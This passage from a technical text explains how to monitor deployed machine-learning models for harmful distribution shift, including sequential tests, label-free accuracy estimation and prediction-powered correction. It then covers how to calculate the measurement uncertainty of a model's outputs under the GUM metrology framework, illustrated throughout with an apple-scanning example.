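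The tolerance lets harmless shifts pass without an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits with distorted ones. Only moving the digits sideways consistently harmed the network, although that change looks trivial to a person. The tolerance also makes the test less sensitive. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labelled test examples left a margin of uncertainty of about 2.5 points on the original error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. An alarm therefore required evidence that the error rate was more than about 7.5 points above its measured starting value. Detecting a 3-point rise would require a smaller tolerance and a larger test set.

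If the shift may be gradual, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so earlier results dilute a recent failure. Suppose the error rate is 8 per cent for 1,000 labelled apples and then jumps to 20 per cent. The average passes 11 per cent only after another 333 apples. One remedy is to start a new test at every apple and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ apples before a false alarm, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average is only 20 apples. Guaranteeing 10,000 requires δ = 0.0001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another method and shows that its average delay falls as the harm grows.

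### Estimating accuracy without labels

Cutting open 560 apples is slow, and in other fields the true answers may take months to arrive or never arrive. NIST lists this lack of answers among the gaps in monitoring. Several methods work around it by estimating accuracy from labelled test data and unlabelled field data, each using an assumption in place of the missing answers.

*Importance weighting* gives more weight to the test apples that resemble those in the field. Suppose the model is right for 95 per cent of red apples and 80 per cent of pale ones, and the test set is 80 per cent red, so accuracy on the test set is 92 per cent. If 40 per cent of the field apples are pale, each pale test apple gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each red one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the estimated field accuracy is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 per cent. In practice, the engineer calculates the weights from whole spectra.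 The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that an apple with a given spectrum is as likely to be browned as before. The test set also has to contain enough apples of every kind found in the field. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 test apples were pale, each pale apple would get a weight of 40, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 610 unweighted apples.

A change of sensor breaks the covariate-shift assumption, as the example of unit B showed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, customers became less active. In another, a database fault wrongly recorded half of them as inactive. The paper compares importance weighting with *optimal transport*, which pairs each new record with a similar labelled one and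 assumes that the recording changed but the customers did not. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

| Method | Customers changed | Recording failed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

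Each method worked well when its assumption held, but otherwise its estimate was worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues recommend reproducing a known recording fault on the labelled data, then weighting that data to account for the change in population. In their experiments, this combination generally improved the estimates. For the scanner, the engineer would apply the offset and gain measured on the tiles to the stored test spectra, run the model on the adjusted spectra, and weight the results to match the apples now in the field. This works only if the tile measurements capture the relevant change in the sensor.

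*Average confidence* estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives an apple a 0.9 probability of being sound, its confidence is 0.9, and the average over all field apples is the estimated accuracy. The probabilities must be well calibrated on the field data, and the shift may have destroyed that calibration. A variant takes the accuracy on the test set and subtracts the fall in average confidence from the test set to the field. If average confidence falls from 95 to 92 per cent and test accuracy was 92 per cent, the estimate is 89 per cent. This corrects for overconfidence that is the same on both sets.

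*Thresholded confidence* comes from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The engineer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test apples below it equals the model's known error rate on the test set. If the error rate is 8 per cent and 8 per cent of test apples have a confidence below 0.71, the threshold is 0.71. If 11 per cent of field apples fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 89 per cent. The method assumes only that the share of apples below the threshold still equals the error rate after the shift. The apples below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong.

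*Disagreement* requires a second model, trained on the same data with a different seed. The estimated error rate is the share of field apples that the two models flag differently. This estimate depends on calibration too, and it fails for the scanner even without a shift, since retrained models disagreed on about 4 per cent of test apples while each was wrong on about 8 per cent. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a trend instead. For many neural networks, agreement between pairs of models on test data and on shifted data follows a straight line, and accuracy follows the same line. Suppose pairs that agree on 96 per cent of test apples agree on 93 per cent in the field, and pairs that agree on 94 per cent agree on 89.5 per cent. Extending the line to a test accuracy of 92 per cent gives an estimated field accuracy of 86 per cent. The two lines do not match for other families of models, such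 as linear ones. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) works out when the pattern occurs in a simplified type of regression, but an engineer with a different model still has to check for the pattern on labelled data from several shifts.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many image and text datasets. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they adjusted the models' confidence on the original data.

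| Shifted data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new kinds | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Thresholded confidence did best throughout, but its estimates were still typically off by about as much as the 3-point loss the maker wants to detect. All the methods did badly when the classes included kinds of animals missing from the training data, and a new apple variety would be a similar case for the scanner. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) found that such estimates are good on average but carry no guarantee for any particular shift, and that they get worse as the true error grows. It instead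 proposes a cautious bound, found by searching for a second classifier that matches the model on labelled data but disagrees with it as much as possible on field data. The bound holds if the model disagrees with the true answers in the field no more than it disagrees with this second classifier.

Adding outside information can help. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that earlier methods rely only on the model under test, whose predictions may be biased after a shift. It adds a foundation model as a second source of evidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of classes in the training data as a reference. Most of its estimates were within 0.1 of the detector's true error rate, and they degraded less than estimates based on average confidence when the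 mix of the detector's predictions shifted. But 0.1 is ten percentage points, and the training mix is a poor reference under label shift.

### Why no label-free method always works

Suppose 100 of 1,000 field apples share an unusual spectrum, and the model classes them as sound. It classifies the other 900 correctly. If the 100 apples are sound, the model is 100 per cent accurate. If a new storage disease has browned them all without changing their spectra, the model is 90 per cent accurate. The model, the labelled test data and the field spectra are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate, which will be wrong by at least 5 percentage points in at least one case. A larger field sample would not help, because the extra spectra would also be the same in both cases.

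Garg and colleagues prove that the field accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the field data. They also show that covariate shift and label shift can explain the same inputs but imply different error rates.

Covariate shift and label shift can even imply opposite changes in accuracy. Suppose a model flags an apple as browned whenever its reading is high. In a test set where half the apples are browned, 90 per cent of the browned apples and 20 per cent of the sound ones read high, so accuracy is 85 per cent. In the field, the share of high readings falls from 55 to 27 per cent. If this is covariate shift, accuracy has risen to 87 per cent. If it is label shift, only 10 per cent of the apples are now browned, and accuracy has fallen to 81 per cent. The readings alone can't show which is true. *Multiaccuracy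 as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the related point that theoretical guarantees depend on how well one classifier could fit both the training and the field labels, which generally cannot be estimated without field labels.

### Correcting an estimate with a few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of labels to measure how wrong the label-free estimate is. Suppose the model's confidence falls below the 0.71 threshold for 11 per cent of 10,000 field apples, so the label-free estimate of the error rate is 11 per cent. The engineer cuts open 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random. The model was wrong about 28 of them (14 per cent), and its confidence was below the threshold for 24 (12 per cent). In this sample, the label-free estimate is 2 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all the apples is 11 + (14 − 12) = 13 per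 cent.

The correction removes the bias on average even if the label-free method is poor, but a poor method can make the estimate noisier than one based on the labels alone, so the engineer can give the label-free part less weight. If the model was both wrong and low in confidence on 16 of the 200 apples, the best weight is about 0.59, and the estimate becomes 14 + 0.59 × (11 − 12) = 13.4 per cent. Its standard error is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the 200 labels alone, so adding the unlabelled scans improves precision as much as about 90 extra labels would. The gain depends on how well low confidence predicts mistakes.

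In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined this correction with the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They calculated each weight only from earlier data to keep the estimate unbiased. Their monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. When they gradually added noise to small photographs, the average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test.

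The combined monitor shortened a delay of 200 steps by about a fifth. The gain was smaller in a test with a language model, where the limit was passed at step 280 and the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 instead of 530. Better models for guessing the missing labels brought the alarm forward, to about step 450 with the strongest model. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm in most of these experiments, so a maker who wants 5 per cent should expect longer delays.

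### Sensitivity and the speed of drift

A shift matters only if the model is sensitive to it. The sugar model described earlier multiplies the difference between two readings by 20, so a fading lamp that lowers both readings equally has no effect. If only one reading falls, by 0.001 a week, the sugar estimate moves by 0.02 percentage points a week. An output's sensitivities to each input form its *Jacobian*, here (20, −20). Multiplying the Jacobian by the rates at which the inputs change gives the rate at which the output changes.

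Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, uses this product to limit how much the expected loss of an unchanged model can vary over a period of length T:

variance of the loss over time ≤ (β²T/π²) × ∫ E‖J(X)·v‖² dt

J is the Jacobian, v is the velocity of the inputs, E is an average over inputs, and the integral runs over the whole period. The constant β limits how much the loss can change for a given change in output. In the sugar example, suppose the estimates start exactly right, the loss is the absolute error (so β = 1) and one reading falls for 50 weeks. The error rises steadily from 0 to 1.0 per cent sugar, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. The bound gives 50² × 0.02²/π² = 0.101, which is 22 per cent above the actual variance. This is about as tight as the bound gets for steady drift. It is looser if the outputs move in different directions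 for different apples, because opposite changes in loss cancel but their squares add up.

The bound concerns variation rather than accuracy, so a model that is equally bad every week has a variance of zero, and an improvement counts as much as a decline. The theorem also requires that changes in the model's output account for the changes in loss. This condition fails if inputs drift into a region where the right answer is harder to predict. Landers simulated such cases, and the bound failed in all 400 runs. Adding a second term for the change in difficulty made the bound hold again, but calculating that term requires knowing how P(Y|X) varies with the input, which the maker would have to learn from labels.

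Besides simulations, Landers used the long-running gas-sensor recordings described earlier, the Air Quality data and a dataset of electricity consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, all of them public. These experiments mainly test a training method, based on the theorem, that penalises sensitivity in the directions where the inputs are likely to drift. On the last five batches of gas-sensor data, accuracy averaged over the gases rose from 57.6 to 68.0 per cent. On Air Quality, when Landers estimated the drift directions only from data available before deployment, the method reduced variation in only four of ten training runs.

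Landers describes the bound as useful "even when loose" but gives no figure for how tight it is on real data, so it is unsuitable as an alarm limit. A related monitoring score is the squared speed of drift times the squared sensitivity. When averaged over two or three periods, this score had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the size of the next change in loss on Air Quality and Tetouan. That is a weak warning sign, and the Tetouan figure comes from only six monthly periods. The maker can use a high score to decide when to cut open more apples.

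### Diagnosing the kind of shift

Hindy and colleagues built a monitor to distinguish causes such as the degraded camera and the new airport described earlier, using the same kind of bet as the sequential test above. A small neural network sees two samples and guesses which is more recent. Without a shift, it is right half the time on average. Each right guess multiplies the bettor's money by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so the game is fair and the running total is a *martingale*. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 100 times the starting stake, which gives it at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Reaching that threshold takes at least 13 rounds, even if every guess is right.

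Hindy and colleagues diagnosed the cause of a shift by running one monitor on the camera images of a simulated taxiing aircraft and another on the aircraft's deviations from the centre line. They attributed the shift to a degraded camera if the image monitor raised an alarm first, and to a new environment if the deviation monitor did. The correct alarm came after about 15 rounds on average when the images contained artificial noise, which was close to the minimum, and after about 22 at a new airport.

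The choice of remedy greatly affected how much accuracy recovered. Camera noise raised the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the camera reduced it to 0.175, while ordinary retraining reduced it only to 0.549. At the new airport, the error rose to 0.771, and retraining with extra weight on recent images reduced it to 0.225.

The diagnosis depends on which monitor responds first, because both eventually respond to either shift. In a further test with noisy images, the image monitor took about 16 rounds to respond and the deviation monitor about 26. When Hindy and colleagues added a third monitor for brightness, it responded first to only 89 per cent of brightness changes. They acknowledge that their shifts do not fit neatly into the categories of covariate, label and concept shift. A constant sensor offset would be harder to diagnose than noise. Unit B's sugar readings, for example,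 are all 0.4 too high, so a monitor on the scanner's outputs might respond quickly and suggest that the apples had changed. Neither monitor measures accuracy, so an alarm does not show whether the shift did any harm.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is only a convention. A better threshold takes account of what each mistake costs. If p is the probability, given the evidence, that accuracy has fallen, staying silent costs p × (cost of a missed failure) on average, and an alarm costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The maker should therefore raise an alarm when

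p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed failure).

Suppose a false alarm costs €2,000 in extra checks and a missed failure costs €50,000 in rejected fruit. The threshold for p is then 2/52, or about 4 per cent. Suppose the engineer, before looking at any labels, sees a 2 per cent chance that accuracy has fallen from 92 to 89 per cent. By Bayes' rule, p reaches the threshold when the labels are about twice as likely under 89 per cent accuracy as under 92. In the sample of 560 apples, p reaches it at 55 mistakes.

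If a missed failure costs only €5,000, the labels have to be about 20 times as likely under a failure as without one, which takes 62 mistakes. The false-alarm rate then falls from about 7 per cent to below 1 per cent, but the chance of missing the failure rises from about 17 to 50 per cent. A maker who finds both rates too high has to label more apples. The cost of a missed failure also depends on how long the failure lasts, so the estimate should cover all the fruit that customers will misjudge before the next check.

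### Delayed and selected labels

All these calculations assume that the labelled apples represent the rest. Delay can bias the sample if mistakes come to light sooner than right answers. Suppose the model is wrong about 80 of 1,000 apples scanned in April. After two weeks, complaints have revealed 40 of the mistakes, while routine checks have confirmed 184 of the 920 right answers. The apparent error rate is 40/224, or 18 per cent, instead of 8. The bias can also go the other way if mistakes take longer to confirm, as with the frauds that Leest and colleagues mention, which may emerge only when a customer reports them. The maker should either wait until nearly all the labels for a month have arrived or compare the month's error rate with those measured for earlier months after the same wait. Both methods delay the alarm by at least the waiting time.

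Selection causes a similar bias, but the engineer can correct it if she knows each apple's chance of being labelled. Suppose the model flags 960 of 10,000 apples. She cuts open all 960 and finds that 780 are sound. She also cuts open 452 of the other 9,040, a random 1 in 20, and finds one browned apple. If she pools the two groups, she counts 781 mistakes in 1,412 apples, an error rate of 55 per cent. But each apple in the 1-in-20 sample stands for 20, so the estimated number of mistakes is 780 + 20 = 800, or 8 per cent of all the apples.

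The estimate of 20 missed apples is based on finding just one, and another random sample could easily have contained none or three. Opening more unflagged apples would make the estimate more precise. If packers never open unflagged apples, neither weighting nor prediction-powered inference can correct the bias, because both need labels from every part of the field data.

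## Calculating the uncertainty of a model's output

An accuracy figure describes a model's performance across many apples. A packer who reads a sugar content of 12.4 per cent for one apple also needs to know how far the true value could reasonably be from 12.4. Metrologists calculate this with the procedure in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which JCGM publishes. They developed the procedure mainly for formulas from physics, and a learned model fits some parts of it better than others.

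### The GUM's procedure

The engineer starts from the *measurement model*, the equation Y = f(X₁, …, Xₙ), and gives each input Xᵢ a standard uncertainty. A *Type A evaluation* uses the statistics of repeated observations, such as the scatter of ten scans. A *Type B evaluation* uses any other information, such as a calibration certificate, a data sheet or experience. If a thermometer's maker guarantees only that it is accurate to within 0.5 degrees, she can treat all errors in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√3, or 0.29 degrees.

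Next she finds each input's *sensitivity coefficient* cᵢ, which is the change in the result per unit change in that input. The *law of propagation of uncertainty* combines these numbers:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over the inputs and the second over all pairs of inputs. The covariance u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the product of the two standard uncertainties and the correlation between the two errors. It is zero for independent errors, but errors at different wavelengths of a spectrum are rarely independent. The simple sugar model multiplies the difference between two readings by 20. If each reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.02, each contributes 0.4 per cent sugar, and independent errors would give √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. But a bright lamp raises both readings, so their errors are correlated, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the uncertainty to 0.18. If the model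 used their sum instead of their difference, the same correlation would raise the uncertainty to 0.78.

Finally, she multiplies u(y) by a *coverage factor* k to get the *expanded uncertainty*. If the errors follow a bell curve, k = 2 gives an interval that contains the true value with a probability of about 95 per cent.

The law of propagation replaces f with a straight line near the measured inputs. This approximation is valid if the model is close to linear over the range of the input errors and the output roughly follows a bell curve (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*). Otherwise, a supplement to the GUM recommends a *Monte Carlo* calculation. A computer draws random values for all the inputs from their distributions, runs the model on each draw and takes the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty.

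### A budget for the apple scanner

An *uncertainty budget* lists each source's contribution to the uncertainty of the output. Suppose a simplified scanner reads a single wavelength, and the sugar estimate rises by 2.0 percentage points for each unit rise in the reading, a sensitivity of 2.0. In the tile trial, the standard deviation of the reading was 0.20 between repeat scans and 0.30 between scanners. Suppose also that the sugar estimate has a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points between retrained versions of the model. This last figure is measured on the output itself, so its sensitivity is 1.

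| Source | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity | Contribution (per cent sugar) | Contribution squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat scans | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Scanner unit | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Retraining | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

If the three sources are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is √0.68 = 0.82 per cent sugar. The scanner unit contributes more than half the variance. If the maker reduces the unit uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.10 by calibrating every unit against a reference tile, the combined uncertainty falls to √(0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16) = 0.60. Averaging four scans of each apple without calibrating would reduce it only to 0.75.

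To be 95 per cent sure that an apple meets a guarantee of at least 12 per cent sugar, a packer needs a reading of about 13.4 per cent before calibration and about 13.0 per cent after it.

The lines that belong in the budget depend on the question. Suppose the packer wants to know which of two apples is sweeter and scans both with the same unit. If the errors from the unit and the model are the same for both apples, they cancel. The uncertainty of the difference is then √(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.57, not √2 × 0.82 = 1.17.

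The estimates in the budget come from small samples, so the coverage factor should be slightly larger than 2. With eight units, five scans per unit and five retrained models, the GUM's formula gives about 16 effective degrees of freedom. The factor for 95 per cent coverage is then 2.1, which raises the expanded uncertainty from 1.65 to about 1.75.

A budget covers only the sources of uncertainty that somebody has included. To check for others, the engineer compares it with the scanner's actual errors on apples that the laboratory has also tested, using several units and several retrained models. Suppose the root mean square error is 1.00 per cent sugar and the laboratory's standard uncertainty is 0.20. The budget and the laboratory's uncertainty together account for a variance of 0.68 + 0.04, which leaves 0.28, or a standard deviation of 0.53. Part of this may be an error that all the retrained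 models share, for example because one wavelength cannot distinguish sugar from another substance. Adding the 0.53 to the budget gives a combined uncertainty of 0.98, which calibrating the units lowers to 0.80. Calibration is still worthwhile, but it helps less than it appeared to under the original budget.

### Where a learned model strains the rules

The GUM does not rule out learned models. Its sixth part, from 2020, covers models whose parameters come from data and, briefly, uncertainty about the choice of model. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* that the framework can in principle cover any learned model with a numerical output. However, such a model rarely satisfies the assumptions behind the usual calculation.

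One assumption is that f is known. Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modelling of measuring systems* that if the physics is fully understood, the model adds no uncertainty of its own, and all the uncertainty comes from the inputs. A learned f is an estimate, and training on different apples would have produced a different one. The retraining line in the budget covers only the part of this uncertainty that appears as variation between the retrained models.

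The GUM also assumes that the user has corrected for every significant systematic effect she recognises. A learned model's error on a given spectrum is entirely systematic, because the model returns the same wrong answer each time it processes that spectrum. Repeating the calculation therefore cannot reveal the error. No single correction can remove it either, because its size and direction vary from apple to apple.

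Errors in the training data can also bias a model's output. According to Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing*, most learned models are trained as if their data contained no errors. Suppose noise makes up 10 per cent of the variance in the training readings. A straight line fitted by least squares is then about 10 per cent too shallow, with a slope of 1.8 if the true slope relating sugar to signal is 2.0. This line is still the best predictor for equally noisy readings. But if a customer averages many scans to remove the noise, the scanner reads too low on sweet apples and too high on sour ones, because the slope is still too shallow.

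*Measurement Uncertainty* (2024) also says that the uncertainty of a physical measurement is fixed for all future measurements under the same assumptions, whereas the uncertainty of a learned model's output changes with every new input. This overstates the difference, since the sensitivities of any nonlinear formula also depend on the input. In practice, though, a maker cannot give one uncertainty on the scanner's data sheet that holds for every apple.

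### When linear propagation fails

Many neural networks consist of units called *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so its slope is 1 above zero and 0 below it. Near zero, where the slope changes, no straight line describes the unit's response to an uncertain input.

The exact answer is available for one ReLU. If its input follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output has

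mean = σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ)

mean square = μσφ(μ/σ) + (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area below it to the left. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. With σ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Mean of the input | Output uncertainty, linear | Output uncertainty, exact |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0 (at the kink) | 0 or 1 | 0.58 |
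| 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 |

At a kink in the model's response, the uncertainty given by linear propagation depends on which side's slope the software uses. Suppose the sugar model has a slope of 2.0 above a certain reading and is flat below it. The repeat and unit uncertainties combine to 0.36 at the input, so linear propagation gives an uncertainty of either 0.72 or 0 per cent sugar at that reading. The correct value is 0.42. Linear propagation also misses a bias, because the average output is 0.29 per cent sugar higher than the output for the average reading. Two standard deviations above the kink, linear propagation overestimates the uncertainty by only 2 per cent.

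Thompson and McCrory (2026), of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, extend these formulas to a whole network with one layer of ReLUs, including the correlations between the ReLUs, in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*. They trained a network with 12 ReLUs to estimate the condition of lithium-ion cells from two electrical measurements, then compared their formulas with Monte Carlo results for 40 test samples. As the number of draws rose from 1,000 to a million, the typical difference between the formula and Monte Carlo means fell from 0.0022 to 0.00007, in line with the square-root rule for random sampling. The test confirms the mathematics but does not show that the intervals contained the cells' true condition, because the calculation holds the trained network fixed and leaves out the uncertainty from training.

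The formulas are exact only for a single layer and bell-shaped input errors, so a deeper network usually needs Monte Carlo. Linear propagation may sometimes be good enough. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) reports that linearisation errors tend to cancel in deep networks of leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope below zero. Lanza and colleagues describe an optical angle sensor for which engineers propagated uncertainty through a network analytically and validated the result by Monte Carlo. The maker can run both methods on a few hundred representative spectra and use the faster one wherever they agree.

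For the full scanner, each Monte Carlo draw starts from the recorded spectrum. The computer adds a random unit deviation and random repeat noise, picks one of the retrained models at random, and saves its sugar estimate. The unit deviation must be a whole spectrum to preserve the correlations between wavelengths. The middle 95 per cent of the saved estimates form the interval.

Lanza and colleagues report that the GUM's supplement recommends a million draws for a 95 per cent interval. Ten thousand are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 1 per cent. More draws cannot make up for having measured only eight units.

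### Two proposals from metrology

Adel and colleagues, also at NPL, arrange seven requirements for evaluating the uncertainty of a learned model, first published by NPL in 2021, as a pyramid. At the base, the model must neither miss real patterns in the data nor learn accidental ones, because an uncertainty estimate cannot make up for model errors that nobody has noticed. The middle layer requires the method to include random effects, report more uncertainty where training data are scarce, and propagate the uncertainty of the inputs. At the top, the method must be both principled and fast enough for large models, though Adel and colleagues acknowledge that methods that save computing time are usually less principled.

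The requirements were not tested in an experiment, and they include no numerical limits for passing or failing. The list is most useful for finding omissions. For example, Thompson and McCrory's formulas meet the requirement on input uncertainty, but for a fixed network they do not account for scarce training data.

*Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models* (Angrisani, Arpaia et al., 2025) proposes calibrating the trained model as if it were an instrument, using a procedure that a laboratory could follow directly. For each of several reference values, the engineer runs the model on 30 different sets of inputs that correspond to that value. The bias is the average prediction minus the reference value, and a line fitted to the averages corrects it. The scatter of the predictions gives the model's own uncertainty by a Type A evaluation.

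The engineer then propagates the uncertainty of the real inputs through the model by Monte Carlo simulation and compares the two results. If the model's contribution to the uncertainty is negligible, the ordinary GUM calculation applies. Otherwise, she improves the training data and starts again.

Angrisani and colleagues first tried this on a circuit for measuring resistance, where the exact formula is known. When the model was trained on 5,000 simulated examples, its uncertainty came close to the 1 per cent target at many reference values, and its result for a real resistor was incompatible with the formula's. With 490,000 examples, the two results were compatible. The team then tried it on a power plant whose output has no practical formula. The model estimated the output from the air's temperature, pressure and humidity and the condenser vacuum. The model contributed an uncertainty of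 0.14 per cent and the inputs 0.77 per cent, so the team treated the model's contribution as negligible.

The figure of 0.14 per cent probably understates the model's contribution to the uncertainty of a single reading. Angrisani and colleagues define the model's uncertainty as the dispersion of the *mean* prediction, which for 30 independent predictions is about 5.5 times smaller than the scatter of single predictions. A plant operator, however, makes one prediction at a time. The model's mean squared error of 21.8 square megawatts corresponds to a typical error of 4.7 megawatts, or about 1 per cent of the output. Some of this error comes from noise that the team added to the data, so the model's true contribution lies between 0.14 and about 1 per cent.

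They do not cover how to combine the two uncertainties when the model's share is too large to ignore, as with the apple scanner. The budget above adds the squares, which assumes that a retrained model responds to input errors in the same way as the old one. That assumption is often close enough. If the sensitivity varies between retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.3 around a mean of 2.0, the extra variance is 0.3² × (0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.012, less than 2 per cent of the total. The Monte Carlo calculation that picks a retrained model for each draw includes this effect automatically.

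### Two ways of sorting uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness that more training data would not remove, such as noise in a scan. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, such as having too few apples of one variety in the training data to determine the model. These kinds are easily confused with Type A and Type B, especially when Type A contributions are described as random deviations and Type B contributions as systematic influences, as Schiering and colleagues do.

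The GUM, however, sorts evaluations by the method used to find the number, whatever the source of the uncertainty. All four combinations therefore occur.

| | Type A: from repeated observations | Type B: from other information |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Scatter of ten scans of one apple | Detector noise taken from a data sheet |
| Epistemic | Spread of five retrained models | Model error inferred from a stated limit |

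An example in Lanza and colleagues' review belongs in the bottom right cell. Polzanski and colleagues took the largest error that a model made in testing and treated all errors up to that limit as equally likely. A largest error of 1.5 per cent sugar gives a standard uncertainty of 1.5/√3 = 0.87. The Naples team used a Type A evaluation for the same kind of error. A drawback of the Type B figure is that the largest error, and therefore the uncertainty, can only stay the same or grow as the test set gets bigger.

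Whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can also depend on who is assessing it. A manufacturer with thousands of scanners can treat the next unit's deviation as random, but for the customer who owns that unit, the deviation is a fixed but unmeasured value, and calibration reduces the uncertainty about it. Angrisani and colleagues also treat the two kinds as dependent on context. An uncertainty budget should therefore name each source and state how it was evaluated, since neither pair of labels conveys both.

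### When the output is a category

The browning flag has no standard deviation, and linear propagation fails for it. The flag's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the calculated uncertainty would always be zero. The GUM deals with categories only in one part, which is about deciding whether a measured quantity meets a limit. That part covers fixed rules and leaves out the uncertainty that training adds.

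Bilson and colleagues propose treating the full set of class probabilities as the result. It plays the same role for a category as a bell curve does for a quantity. They list five sources that should influence the probabilities:

- errors in the training data, including wrong labels
- inputs that cannot fully distinguish the classes
- the choice of the type of model
- the estimated parameters of that model
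- errors in the new input.

Different measures can summarise a model's class probabilities as a single number, but they can give different results. Suppose a model sorts apples into six classes. For one apple, it gives the most likely class a probability of 0.50 and the other five 0.10 each. For another, it gives the two most likely classes 0.50 and 0.46 and the other four 0.01 each. *Entropy*, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all classes are equally likely, is 0.84 for the first apple and 0.50 for the second. Wilcox's variation ratio, which depends only on the highest probability, is 0.60 for both.

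Bilson and colleagues therefore recommend passing all the probabilities to any later calculation. Suppose the scanner uses separate sugar formulas for sound and browned fruit, which give 12.0 and 11.0 per cent for the same spectrum, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.6. If the probability of browning is 0.2, the best estimate is 0.8 × 12.0 + 0.2 × 11.0 = 11.8. Its variance is 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (12.0 − 11.0)² = 0.52, so the standard uncertainty is 0.72. Using only the most likely class would give 12.0 and understate the standard uncertainty as 0.6.

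They tested the framework on satellite images and on heart monitoring. In the satellite test, a Bayesian model classified the pixels of a 20-by-20-kilometre area of Scotland as forest, cropland, grassland or settlements. The model accounted for four of the five sources of uncertainty, all except the choice of model. They trained it on a tenth of the pixels from June 2020. It misclassified 1.2 per cent of the remaining pixels from that date, but 5.7 per cent of pixels from June 2021.

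The probabilities deteriorated even more than the classifications. *Cross-entropy*, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.08 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the score from knowing only how common each class is. The model became less certain in 2021, but evidently not by enough. The test was also easy, because Bilson and colleagues kept only pixels whose class had stayed the same for three years and which an existing classifier had labelled with more than 95 per cent confidence.

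The heart monitoring test used light signals from wearable devices to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A neural network trained on 110 patients misclassified 20.9 per cent of the signal segments from 24 other patients. Its cross-entropy was 0.87, so its probabilities were only slightly more informative than the overall frequency of the condition. Including errors in the input signals would have taken too much computing time, so the reported probabilities do not explicitly account for a change of device.

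### Intervals from machine learning, and what a shift does to them

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained with different seeds or data, and the spread of their outputs is used as the uncertainty. The retraining line in the budget is this kind of estimate. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each adjustable number instead of a single value, and training narrows the distributions. Calculating these distributions exactly is normally too slow, so engineers use approximations. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, for example, they run the network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and treat the variation in its outputs as uncertainty.

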